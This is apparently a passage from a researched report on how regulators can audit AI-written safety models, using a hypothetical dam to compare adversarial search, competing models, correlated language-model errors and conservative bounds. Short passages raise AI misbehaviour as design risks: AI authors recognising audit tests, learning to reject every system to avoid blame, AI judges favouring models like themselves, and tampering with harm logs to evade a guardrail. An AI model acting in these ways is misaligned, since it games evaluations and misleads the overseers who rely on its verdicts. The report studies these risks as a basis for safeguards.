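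Sampling takes less computation. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, compute the result at randomly chosen parameter values, fit a simple curve through them and search the curve for its highest or lowest point. They guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the curve is accurate to within a known margin for all but a small share of the parameter values. This is good enough to find many reversals, but it can't rule one out, because a model's author who wanted to hide a failure could place it within that small share.

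Parametric methods vary the numbers in an existing model. They can change the chance of operator error only if the model includes an operator, so an auditor still has to write alternative models that include the places and people the original left out.

### How unusual is the submitted model?

Miao and colleagues' m-value measures how extreme a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run on the same data. If t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the acceptable ones, then

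m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

A result in the middle of the distribution has an m-value near 1, and one with only 1% of analyses beyond it has an m-value of 0.02. A p-value is instead based on how the result of one fixed analysis would vary with new data.

Their procedure for estimating it, called Agentic Bootstrap, uses AI agents to produce the acceptable analyses. For the immigration question, they used agents with opposing beliefs and agents with none, 20 of each kind, and logged every analysis instead of only the chosen ones. This gave more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed review, for about $100. They then compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with this collection. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had been typical. Among the statistically significant human analyses, the share was 40%.

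Miao and colleagues take this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so some of the excess may be due to people exploring more widely than the agents. Wider exploration would make more of their results look extreme even without selection.

For a safety verdict, an auditor needs only the share of permissible models that give a risk as low as the submitted one or lower. If the 16 dam models are equally likely, that share is 1 in 16, or 6%. If honest drafts scatter as in the earlier best-of-many calculation, about 0.15% of them would give a risk that low. Either the author was very lucky or something pushed the estimate down, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the logs.

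But a high m-value wouldn't show that the dam is safe. Suppose the submitted estimate is 0.0008, exactly in the middle of the permissible models, so that the m-value is 1. With the same scatter, about 35% of those models would still exceed the limit. An auditor should therefore report both the m-value and the share of models that exceed the limit.

Both numbers depend on which agents do the sampling. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with another company's model, 93% of the decisions about which human analyses were extreme stayed the same. The measure is therefore fairly reproducible, but AI systems trained on similar text could all omit the same things, and this measure, like ForkSCOPE, would not detect an omission that every agent shares.

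Agents with opposing beliefs help because they explore choices that a neutral agent might never try. For the dam, an auditor could tell one agent to represent the lower town and another to distrust the gates. The auditor can only assign viewpoints that someone has thought of, so they should ask people who live along the river before writing the prompts.

### Can a search reverse any verdict?

The main objection to adversarial search is that a search over a wide enough set of assumptions will find some that reverse almost any verdict. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (Hu and Yang, 2026) proves a version of this for linear regression. Given enough candidate variables, an analyst can very probably find one that reverses the sign of a chosen effect, and the reversed result can look statistically strong.

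*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) defines the leverage of a test as the chance of a positive result when a hypothesis is true divided by the chance when it is false. If researchers search without limit, both chances approach 1, so the leverage does too and a positive result becomes uninformative. The same applies to an auditor searching for assumptions that reverse a verdict. If the search finds a reversal for 99% of unsafe dams and 95% of safe ones, the leverage is only 1.04, and finding a reversal is hardly any evidence of danger.

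Sala-i-Martin made this complaint about extreme bounds. Earlier researchers had applied Leamer's test to the causes of economic growth, and almost nothing passed. Sala-i-Martin tested 59 variables, using 30,856 regressions for each, and 58 failed. A single contrary regression was enough for a variable to fail, even if the variable was significant in 99% of the others. The only one to pass was the share of the population that is Confucian, which is high mainly in the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

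He responded by looking at the whole distribution of estimates instead of just its ends. He gave more weight to regressions that fitted the data better, then measured how much of the distribution lay on one side of zero. For 21 of the 59 variables, at least 95% did. This seems a better way to learn what usually goes with growth, since one odd regression shouldn't outweigh thousands of sensible ones.

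A majority vote among models is a poor way to decide whether a dam is safe. Suppose 95 of 100 equally plausible models put the yearly risk at 0.0005 and the other five put it at 0.05. The controller passes in 95% of the models, but the average risk is 0.0030, three times the limit, and most of it comes from the five outvoted models. Weighting the models by fit is also a problem because, as Sala-i-Martin acknowledged, a model can fit well for the wrong reasons. For the dam, fit can't distinguish between the two rainfall curves, and no rainfall record can establish whether the model should include the lower town.

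So an auditor can't dismiss a reversal because it is rare, but has to limit which assumptions count. McAleer and Pagan objected that extreme bounds are arbitrary in the same way as selective reporting, because someone must choose the set of assumptions. An opponent of the dam could widen the set until the controller fails, and an operator could narrow it until the controller passes. The best protection is for someone with no stake in the verdict to fix the set before anyone runs the search, and to hold the alternatives to the same standard as the submitted assumptions. Hu and Yang suggest using independent data to detect contrived results, which would work here too. A rainfall curve picked only to make the dam fail will probably be a poor fit to data from the next valley.

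### What to do with a reversal

Leamer advised that, after a reversal, people should suspend judgement or work harder to narrow the set of assumptions. An auditor has to decide whether the system may operate in the meantime, so the reversal should count against the system until the model's author resolves it. The author can provide evidence that rules out the unfavourable assumption, or widen the model's bound to cover both assumptions and show that the controller still passes. If the author can do neither, the auditor should reject the model.

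The dam's three reversals call for different responses:

- **The lower town.** The town exists, so there is no evidence to wait for. The author should survey the river beyond 20 kilometres and extend the model. If the estimate is then about 0.00134, the controller fails.
- **The rainfall curve.** The gauge record can't settle this, but records from neighbouring valleys might. Until they do, the model should allow for both curves, which also makes the controller fail.
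- **Operator error and hourly steps.** Running the model in hourly steps is cheap and removes any need to argue about the time step. The estimate rises to 0.00084, and operator error is then enough to reverse the verdict by itself. The auditor should ask for records of how operators have behaved in past storms.

After a rejection, the operator could keep the reservoir lower in the storm season or add a gate, and then submit a new model. A search that identifies which assumption flips the verdict also helps to show what to fix.

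The rule for the interim matters because an operator can keep a favourable assumption for years while waiting for evidence, as TEPCO did before the tsunami.

### Which failures would a search have found?

A search would probably have caught several of the industry failures. The three choices in banks' trading models allow only eight combinations, and an auditor could have run them all on each bank's portfolio. In the Reactor Safety Study, the curve for the control rods was a single choice that a search could have changed. Testing Volkswagen's updated diesels at different temperatures would soon have taken them outside their thermal window. For a forest-carbon project, an auditor could have tried each defensible reference region and seen how many credits depended on the choice.

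In other cases somebody did find an assumption that flipped the verdict, but the verdict stood. TEPCO had an estimate of a 15.7-metre wave, the NRC had its staff's calculations beyond 50 miles, and European regulators knew about the gap in fuel use. A better search would have added little here, because no rule required anyone to act on what had been found.

An adversarial search would probably have missed the problem with the German banks' default estimates, as a register would have. An auditor could have shown that slightly higher estimates would require more capital, but that is true of honest banks too.

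A search would also have failed if the permissible set left out the assumption that mattered. If an auditor in early 2002 had varied only the inputs to the civil engineers' tsunami method, the results might have stayed near 6 metres, because the method ignored prehistoric tsunamis and TEPCO assumed no great earthquake off Fukushima. Leamer called the edge of the set the "horizon" and warned that there is "no formal way to know" what lies beyond it. He suggested studying anomalies, the observations that the existing models don't explain. At the dam, an old high-water mark on a church in the lower town could alert an auditor to a past flood that no model in the set can produce.

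## Does it help to build several models and follow the most pessimistic?

An auditor who searches one author's model can easily miss something that neither the auditor nor the author thought of. A second author who starts from nothing might include the lower town because they looked at a different map. Models of the same system built separately by different authors are called competing models. The strictest way to use them is to approve an AI system only if it passes on every one.

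Suppose three authors model the dam and estimate the yearly flood probability at 0.0002, 0.0006 and 0.0018, against a limit of 0.0010. The controller fails under the most-pessimistic rule because 0.0018 is over the limit. It would pass a majority vote by two to one, and it would also pass on the average, which is 0.00087. Without the 0.0002 model, the average would have been 0.0012 and the controller would have failed. An operator who dislikes an average can therefore lower it by adding an optimistic model. Under the most-pessimistic rule, adding a model can never turn a fail into a pass.

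An ordinary average of three models is never less than a third of the highest estimate, so any estimate above 0.0030 makes the average fail. A geometric mean, which the Reactor Safety Study used for its control rods, has no such minimum. If the highest of the three estimates were 0.0040, the ordinary average would be 0.0016, which fails, but the geometric mean would be 0.00078, which passes.

Averaging makes sense when authors' errors are random, because the errors then partly cancel. It does little when the authors all err in the same direction. Voting can overrule a correct minority, as when 95 dam models outvoted the other five in the earlier example. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%. In a law exam,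 nobody knows in advance which dissenting model is right. Under the most-pessimistic rule, a warning from any one model is enough to reject a system, so the rule sometimes rejects a safe one.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of missing a hazard and so passing an unsafe system, and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one. If their errors are independent, all three miss the hazard with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. All three accept a safe system with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, so following the most pessimistic model rejects about 14% of safe systems.

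Misses often have a common cause, however, such as a gap in the rainfall data that every author used. Reliability engineers allow for this with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause affecting all the components at once. The two emergency pumps in the nuclear example had a β of one tenth. For three models that each miss with probability p,

P(all three miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

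If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, the probability that all three models miss is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205. That is about 20 times the probability for independent models, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

| Rule | Hazards missed if independent | Hazards missed if a fifth of misses are shared | Safe systems rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% | 5% |
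| Majority of three | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must pass | 0.1% | 2% | 14% |

If the models miss hazards independently, the most-pessimistic rule lets through 1/28 as many hazards as a majority vote. If β is a fifth, it lets through about half as many, while still rejecting 20 times as many safe systems (assuming false alarms are independent). Adding more models doesn't solve this, because ten would still miss about 2% of hazards and would reject 40% of safe systems. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for equally correlated language models, whose combined error can approach a floor above zero however many are added. The value of the rule therefore depends mostly on β.

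### Twenty-seven programmers

Software engineers met this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a voter picks the majority output. Its supporters assumed that the programs would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two American universities, who each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

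Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed on the same input 325 times, when about two shared failures would be expected by chance.

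About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson believed the specification didn't cause these mistakes. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, it would be a problem for audits of world models, because reviewers would remove the odd assumptions and leave the errors that other authors are most likely to share.

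Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had concluded only that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they were useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Combinations of five agent tools, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points instead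 of the smallest circle that contains them.

Combining versions still helped. The average version failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed 131 times. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single version.

### Do language models share their errors?

Nobody has a right answer to compare with for the dam, as they do for a program, so it matters whether language models tend to make the same mistakes in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two language models both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even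 when they came from different developers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 language models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The paper also found that AI judges gave higher scores to language models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. If an AI reviewer is asked whether one of the dam models is needlessly alarming, it may therefore favour the models most like those it would write itself.

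Using AIs from several companies may not help much either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of frontier AI judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family.

The most-pessimistic rule fails only when every model misses the hazard, and correlations between pairs can badly understate how often that happens. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model fitted to their average pairwise correlation predicted 0.11%. Sixteen is a small count, but even the lower end of the confidence interval for the rate, 1.9%, is 17 times the prediction. Assuming that some failures affect every model at once, as the beta-factor formula does, seems to describe these errors better than assuming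 a mild tendency to agree.

Other research used forecasts, which are closer to what a world model's author has to produce. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older language models from different companies about 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both rightly give an event a 30% chance will have the same "error" whether or not it happens. But all three models also overestimated how often events would occur, a real shared bias that might err on the safe side in a flood model. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the correlation between models rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on events after their training data ended, perhaps because they all fell back on similar base rates. An unprecedented flood would also be missing from the training data.

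For numerical estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small language models to questions that people can only answer roughly. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, N estimates carry as much information as this many independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

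Repeated estimates from one language model had a correlation (ρ) of about 0.91, so 30 of them were equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates. With different language models, ρ was 0.59, and 30 estimates were equivalent to 1.65. Every language model's estimates were too high on average. Averaging across all 15 models would have reduced independent biases nearly fourfold, but it didn't reduce these at all. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives a similar figure for a sorting task, in which five language models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

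None of this research measured β for world models. Most of it used questions with one right answer, whereas the AIs writing the dam's world models mainly make judgements, on which language models may differ more. For instance, when Bertran and colleagues gave different language models the same instructions as AI analysts, their rates of support were quite different on two of the three questions. Still, a regulator who assumed independence would go against nearly all the evidence.

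### How to keep authors apart

A regulator can lower β by giving the authors as little in common as possible. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured which differences help. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems and then combined the programs in groups that voted. A score of 1 means that voting gained as much reliability as it would with independent failures. For groups of three, the scores were:

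| What varied | Same for all three programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the language model helped most, but even the mixed groups got less than half of the possible gain. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases (such as the largest permitted input), which are the main focus of a safety analysis.

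So the dam's modellers should use AI systems from different developers, though that is far from enough. Using different modelling languages might matter more for world models than for code, because if a tool handles only daily steps, everyone who used it would have to make the same simplification. Changing the prompt's style did almost nothing here, but Miao and colleagues' agents reached opposite conclusions when their prompts contained opposite beliefs. A regulator should therefore vary what the modellers are told to look for, perhaps by asking one to assume that the dam is dangerous and find out how.

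The authors also need different data. If all three rely on the same forty years of gauge readings, they will all miss the enormous flood in the older record. Withholding good data from an author would only make that author's model worse, so it is better to let each author find their own data.

Authors should finish their own models before seeing one another's. Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a language model read each other's estimates and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the error its members shared was unchanged. An auditor who saw only the final estimates would take their agreement as evidence that they were right.

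### Who chooses and pays

Authors could differ in all these ways and still favour a pass if the operator hires them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements. According to the researchers' summary of the study, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did.

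The experiment covered 473 plants. For a random half, Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

In the ordinary plants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, these false reports fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

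Because the experiment made all the changes at once, it can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforce each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor despite the checks.

For AI-written world models, a regulator could likewise choose the authors and pay them from a fund that all operators contribute to, so that an operator couldn't reward a lenient author with more work. The repeat measurements are harder to copy, because nobody can measure the true flood risk the way an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe. The regulator could instead give authors test systems whose hazards it already knows. With 500 such hazards and the miss rates above, the number missed by all three authors would be about ten if β were a fifth, and probably none or one if their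 misses were independent.

A test like this can reveal that β is large, but it can't prove that β is tiny. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A capable AI author might also recognise such a test.

### Vetoes, shopping and the brief

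Under the most-pessimistic rule, a single needlessly pessimistic model can block every controller. For example, no controller would pass if one author assumed that the operators always panic. Authors may also err toward pessimism because nobody blames them for predicting a flood that doesn't happen. An AI author that loses reward only for missed hazards could learn to write models that reject everything, so the test systems should include safe ones, and authors should lose credit for false alarms too.

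The regulator also needs a way to reject a bad model without giving the operator an excuse to dismiss every warning. The rules for an adversarial search would work here too. Reviewers would judge the assumptions before seeing any verdicts, and a failing verdict would then stand until the operator produced evidence against it.

An operator who can choose the authors can defeat the rule. In the best-of-many calculation, an honest draft had about a 1% chance of passing the unsafe dam, so three independent drafts would all pass about once in a million attempts. But an operator who commissions 300 drafts can expect about three to pass, and can submit those as three competing models. To prevent this, the regulator should register each commission before work starts and count every model that results.

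The hardest weakness to fix is the commissioning brief, the instructions on what to model. If the brief covers flood risk only within 20 kilometres of the dam, every author will leave out the lower town. For that hazard β is 1, so a hundred honest authors would be no better than one. Ron and colleagues traced some of the shared failures they found to an ambiguity in the common specification about how to measure an angle.

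Several versions of the brief won't help if one person writes them all. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which the same author wrote specifications in three languages, and they judged the independence to be "syntactic only". For the dam, people from both towns could each write a brief, or the regulator could ask only for the risk to anyone the dam might harm and let each author decide how far downstream that risk extends.

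### The rule in the industry cases

The most-pessimistic rule would have made the clearest difference at Fukushima. The plant would have failed a safety assessment based on the 2008 tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres until TEPCO had built defences or found evidence against the estimate. Averaging that estimate with the official 5.7 metres gives 10.7 metres, which would have suggested only a shallow flood at the site. But the rule would probably have made no difference in 2002, because a second modeller would have used the same professional standard.

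The NRC already has its own risk models of American plants, so it could grade each fault by whichever result is worse, its own or the operator's. But for the spent-fuel decision, several teams following the NRC's normal instructions would all have stopped their analysis at 50 miles.

With cars, using the highest resistance that any laboratory measured would have closed part of the gap in fuel consumption, as long as carmakers didn't choose the laboratories. It wouldn't have helped with air conditioning, because the test rules left that out at every laboratory.

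A supervisor who took the highest of several risk figures from banks' trading models in 2006 would have required more capital, but the models would all have shared data, mostly from calm years. The problem with the German banks' default estimates was incentives, since the estimates used to set capital requirements all came from banks that benefited from low ones.

If Verra had followed the most pessimistic baseline, the forest carbon projects that West and colleagues examined would have earned only about 6% of the credits they expected. That would have protected the companies buying credits, but if Mitchard and colleagues' objections are right, some projects that did save forest would have lost most of their income.

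## How much protection do conservative bounds give?

Competing models protect the towns below a dam only if their authors make different mistakes. A regulator who expects shared mistakes can use a conservative bound, a limit or margin set so that errors overstate the risk. In worst-case verification, the verifier checks the controller against a set of models and reports the highest risk it finds. A regulator can instead add a fixed margin to the author's estimate, for example by doubling it. A third option is a floor, which stops the estimate from counting for less than some fraction of the result from a standard model that the author did not write.

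For the dam with two towns below it, the limit is 0.0010 and the author's model gives 0.00067. All three bounds reject the controller:

| Bound | Calculation | Risk that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Highest of the sixteen models | 0.0040 |
| Fixed margin | 2 × 0.00067 | 0.0013 |
| Floor | 72.5% of the reference model's 0.0040 | 0.0029 |

The fixed margin is the easiest to game, because it multiplies whatever number the author submits. An author who expects the regulator to double the estimate can look for assumptions that halve it. In the earlier best-of-many calculation, an honest draft would now need an estimate of 0.0005 instead of 0.0010 to pass. That cuts the chance of at least one pass in 100 drafts from 65% to under 3%, but with 10,000 drafts the chance is still 93%.

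A margin can also come from an error analysis. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) adds error terms, including one for inaccuracy in a behavioural model, to an estimated risk to get an upper bound. This works for errors that somebody has thought of, but an author who forgot the lower town wouldn't include a term for it.

With a floor, the author's optimism has no further benefit after a 27.5% reduction. The author's model can get an otherwise rejected controller accepted only if the standard model estimates that controller's risk at between 0.0010 and 0.0014, so most of the protection depends on the standard model.

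### Checking a whole set of models

A Markov decision process describes a system as a set of states, the actions available in each and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys a version in which those probabilities are uncertain. The model's author specifies a set of possible values, and an imaginary adversary called "nature" picks the ones that are worst for the controller. In the simplest case, each probability has its own interval, like the 1% to 6% chance that the reservoir rises into the next band. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can solve models of this kind.

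Worst cases compound over time. If the average chance of a rise is 3% an hour, five rises in a row have a probability of 0.03⁵. If the model allows a 6% chance every hour, the worst-case probability is 0.06⁵, which is 32 times as high.

The bound also depends on whether the model lets uncertain quantities vary separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that nobody knows how quickly the dam's operators react to alarms. With quick operators, the flood risk is 0.0002 from missed alarms and 0.0007 from mistaken overrides of the controller. With slow operators, these risks are 0.0008 and 0.0001. The total is 0.0009 either way, so the controller passes. If the model lets the two risks vary separately, its worst case combines the missed alarms of slow operators with the mistaken overrides of quick ones. The total is then 0.0015 and the controller fails, although no real operator has both of these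 high risks. Models that let risks vary separately are often easier to solve, so a verifier may use one to save computation and reject a safe system as a result.

A more general tool is the credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that also contains every weighted average of its members. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.28 to 0.7. A credal set can range from a single distribution to all possible distributions, which represents complete ignorance. An average can't exceed its highest member, so adding every weighted average of the sixteen dam models leaves the worst case at 0.0040. The author therefore can't improve the verdict by arguing that the unfavourable models deserve little weight.

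### When the true model is not in the set

Even a set of detailed models may not include one that matches the real river. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for this situation. An ordinary Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong when none of its hypotheses is true, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). An infra-Bayesian agent judges each plan by its lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value that any model in its set gives the plan. If a year without a flood has value 1 and a year with a flood has value 0, the lower expectation is 1 minus the highest flood probability in the set.

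The members of the set are slightly more complicated than probability distributions. Each has a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and gives a result f the value

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b

The offset records what possibilities that observations have ruled out contributed to a plan's value. Suppose a model gives even odds of a wet or a dry winter, and a plan gives a 98% chance of no flood in a wet winter and 100% in a dry one. The plan's value is 0.99 beforehand. After a wet winter, an ordinary Bayesian drops the dry branch and values the plan at 0.98. The infra-Bayesian update first keeps the dry branch's contribution as an offset, so the value is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 = 0.99, and then rescales the whole set. Keeping the offset helps stop an agent from abandoning a plan halfway through because a different member of the set has become the worst case.

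A hypothesis can also be incomplete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which ARIA partly funded, includes models that constrain the outcome of only one recommended action in each state and allow any outcome after other actions. For the dam, a hypothesis might contain only the claim that the gates open on command at least 99% of the time. The real river could fit this hypothesis however much rain falls, but because the hypothesis allows unlimited rain, flooding is certain in its worst case. To get a useful bound, the hypothesis's author has to add claims about rainfall, and any of those may be false.

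Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents, meaning that its worst shortfall from the best possible policy was smaller. The agent handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so it is far from able to verify a dam.

### Risks that may be linked

Worst-case verification is closer to practical use for AI agents that handle files. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate the highest risk that any correlation between the failures could produce. In their example, an agent redacts sensitive data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and the redaction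 tool fails with probability 0.1.

If these events are independent, sensitive data from the first file survive with probability 0.09, and the risk of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, and never when the second file is sensitive too. The risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it will stop the transfer only if it uses the worst-case calculation.

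The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that they prove never understates the worst case. They tested it on 197 sequences of computer commands. A method that assumed independence caught 60% of the sequences whose worst-case risk exceeded the 20% limit. The new method caught all of them and blocked no others, taking about a fifth of a second on average. Because the failure probabilities were random and the correct answer was a worst-case calculation, the test shows that the approximation is accurate but doesn't show whether it prevents real leaks.

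Knowing how failures are linked can make the bound much tighter, but somebody has to supply that knowledge. If an author declares that two dam gates fail independently, a joint failure looks much rarer, as with the emergency pumps in the nuclear example. That declaration is another permissible assumption and belongs in the register.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A bound that covers every conceivable model is useless, because some model will always predict disaster. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose taking the worst case over only the theories that remain plausible given the data. They compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote might overrule that member, but the most worried member's estimate of the risk is always at least as high as the correct one. The method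 drops members whose theories have become too improbable.

It ranks the theories by posterior probability. It then keeps each theory that has at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let δ (delta) be the acceptable chance that the bound fails. If

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in the set however much data arrives. The true probability of harm is therefore no higher than the highest one in the set.

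Suppose the sixteen dam models are theories of how often floods happen, each with a prior of 1/16. For δ = 5%, α must be below about 0.003. Forty years without a flood barely changes the theories' relative odds, so with α that low all sixteen stay and the bound is 0.0040. If someone sets α to 0.3, only the three theories that predict the fewest floods remain, because the flood-free record slightly favours them. The bound drops to 0.00096 and the controller passes. The proof doesn't cover such a large α, but a reviewer who saw only the result wouldn't know that.

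Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers that exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. The agent knew the form of the reward rule but not which of 1,024 versions was true. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small α made the guardrail reject almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the machine often exploded. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the versions.

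The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. An author who gives the heavy-tailed rainfall curve a prior of zero removes it permanently. The guarantee also assumes that someone can compute the posterior probabilities and that the data contain information about harm. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might reduce this caution in the agent.

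They also consider what happens if the record of harm is wrong. The theory "a flood happened" and the theory "the log shows a flood" make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the log. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the set until then. If the first theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues' later design for a disinterested predictor, from their 2026 paper, keeps the Bayesian approach but changes the guardrail. The guardrail compares the predicted risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it, and blocks the answer if the difference is too large. The predictor estimates the posterior probability, which averages over theories, instead of using the most cautious plausible theory. They suggest a conservative margin to allow for the gap between the trained predictor and the ideal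 posterior. This margin covers errors in computing the posterior, but not a hazard that the posterior itself underestimates.

### The Basel output floor

Bank regulators have adopted a floor. Under the final Basel III standards, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other holdings, each multiplied by a risk weight) can't fall below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a capital ratio of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion.

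Regnology's *What is Basel 3.1?* explains that the floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank can still use a very low estimate for one portfolio if its estimates for others are high enough. Similarly, estimates for ten dams could meet a floor on total flood risk even if the estimate for one dangerous dam was too low, as long as those for the nine safe dams were high enough.

In the EU, most of the Basel III package has applied since January 2025, with full implementation due in 2030. The UK published its final rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and phase in the full floor by 2030. The Bank of England's *PS1/26* (2026) defends the floor as giving banks a more consistent and level playing field. The cost looks modest because UK regulators expect the whole package to raise major banks' capital requirements by less than 1% by 2030, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel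 III* (2026).

The US proposal of March 2026 has no output floor. This hardly matters for credit and operational risk, because the proposal removes banks' own models there. But banks could still use their own models for market risk, and the standard result would cap the requirement, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). Unlike a floor, a cap gives the bank whichever result is lower. If a dam regulator used the same rule, it would accept the author's 0.00067 and the controller would pass.

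Michael Barr, the Fed governor who voted against the proposal, objected that it was weaker than the Basel standard in more than 20 material ways, including this one, and warned of an international "race to the bottom". Michelle Bowman, also of the Fed, rejected "blind adherence" to global standards, according to *US blows the floors off Basel III*, which notes that US regulators had fought hard to get the floors.

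The best argument for trusting banks' models of market risk is that trading produces daily data, which allow much better calibration than loan defaults do. The proposal would also replace value-at-risk with a measure of how large the worst losses are, and raise risk-weighted assets for market risk by about 20%. Each trading desk would have to pass tests against actual results, though failing would probably have no binding consequences for at least three years. However, daily data did not reveal the weakness of banks' models before the 2008 crisis. A floor based on the standard method doesn't depend on the bank's recent losses, so it is most useful when those losses are misleadingly low.

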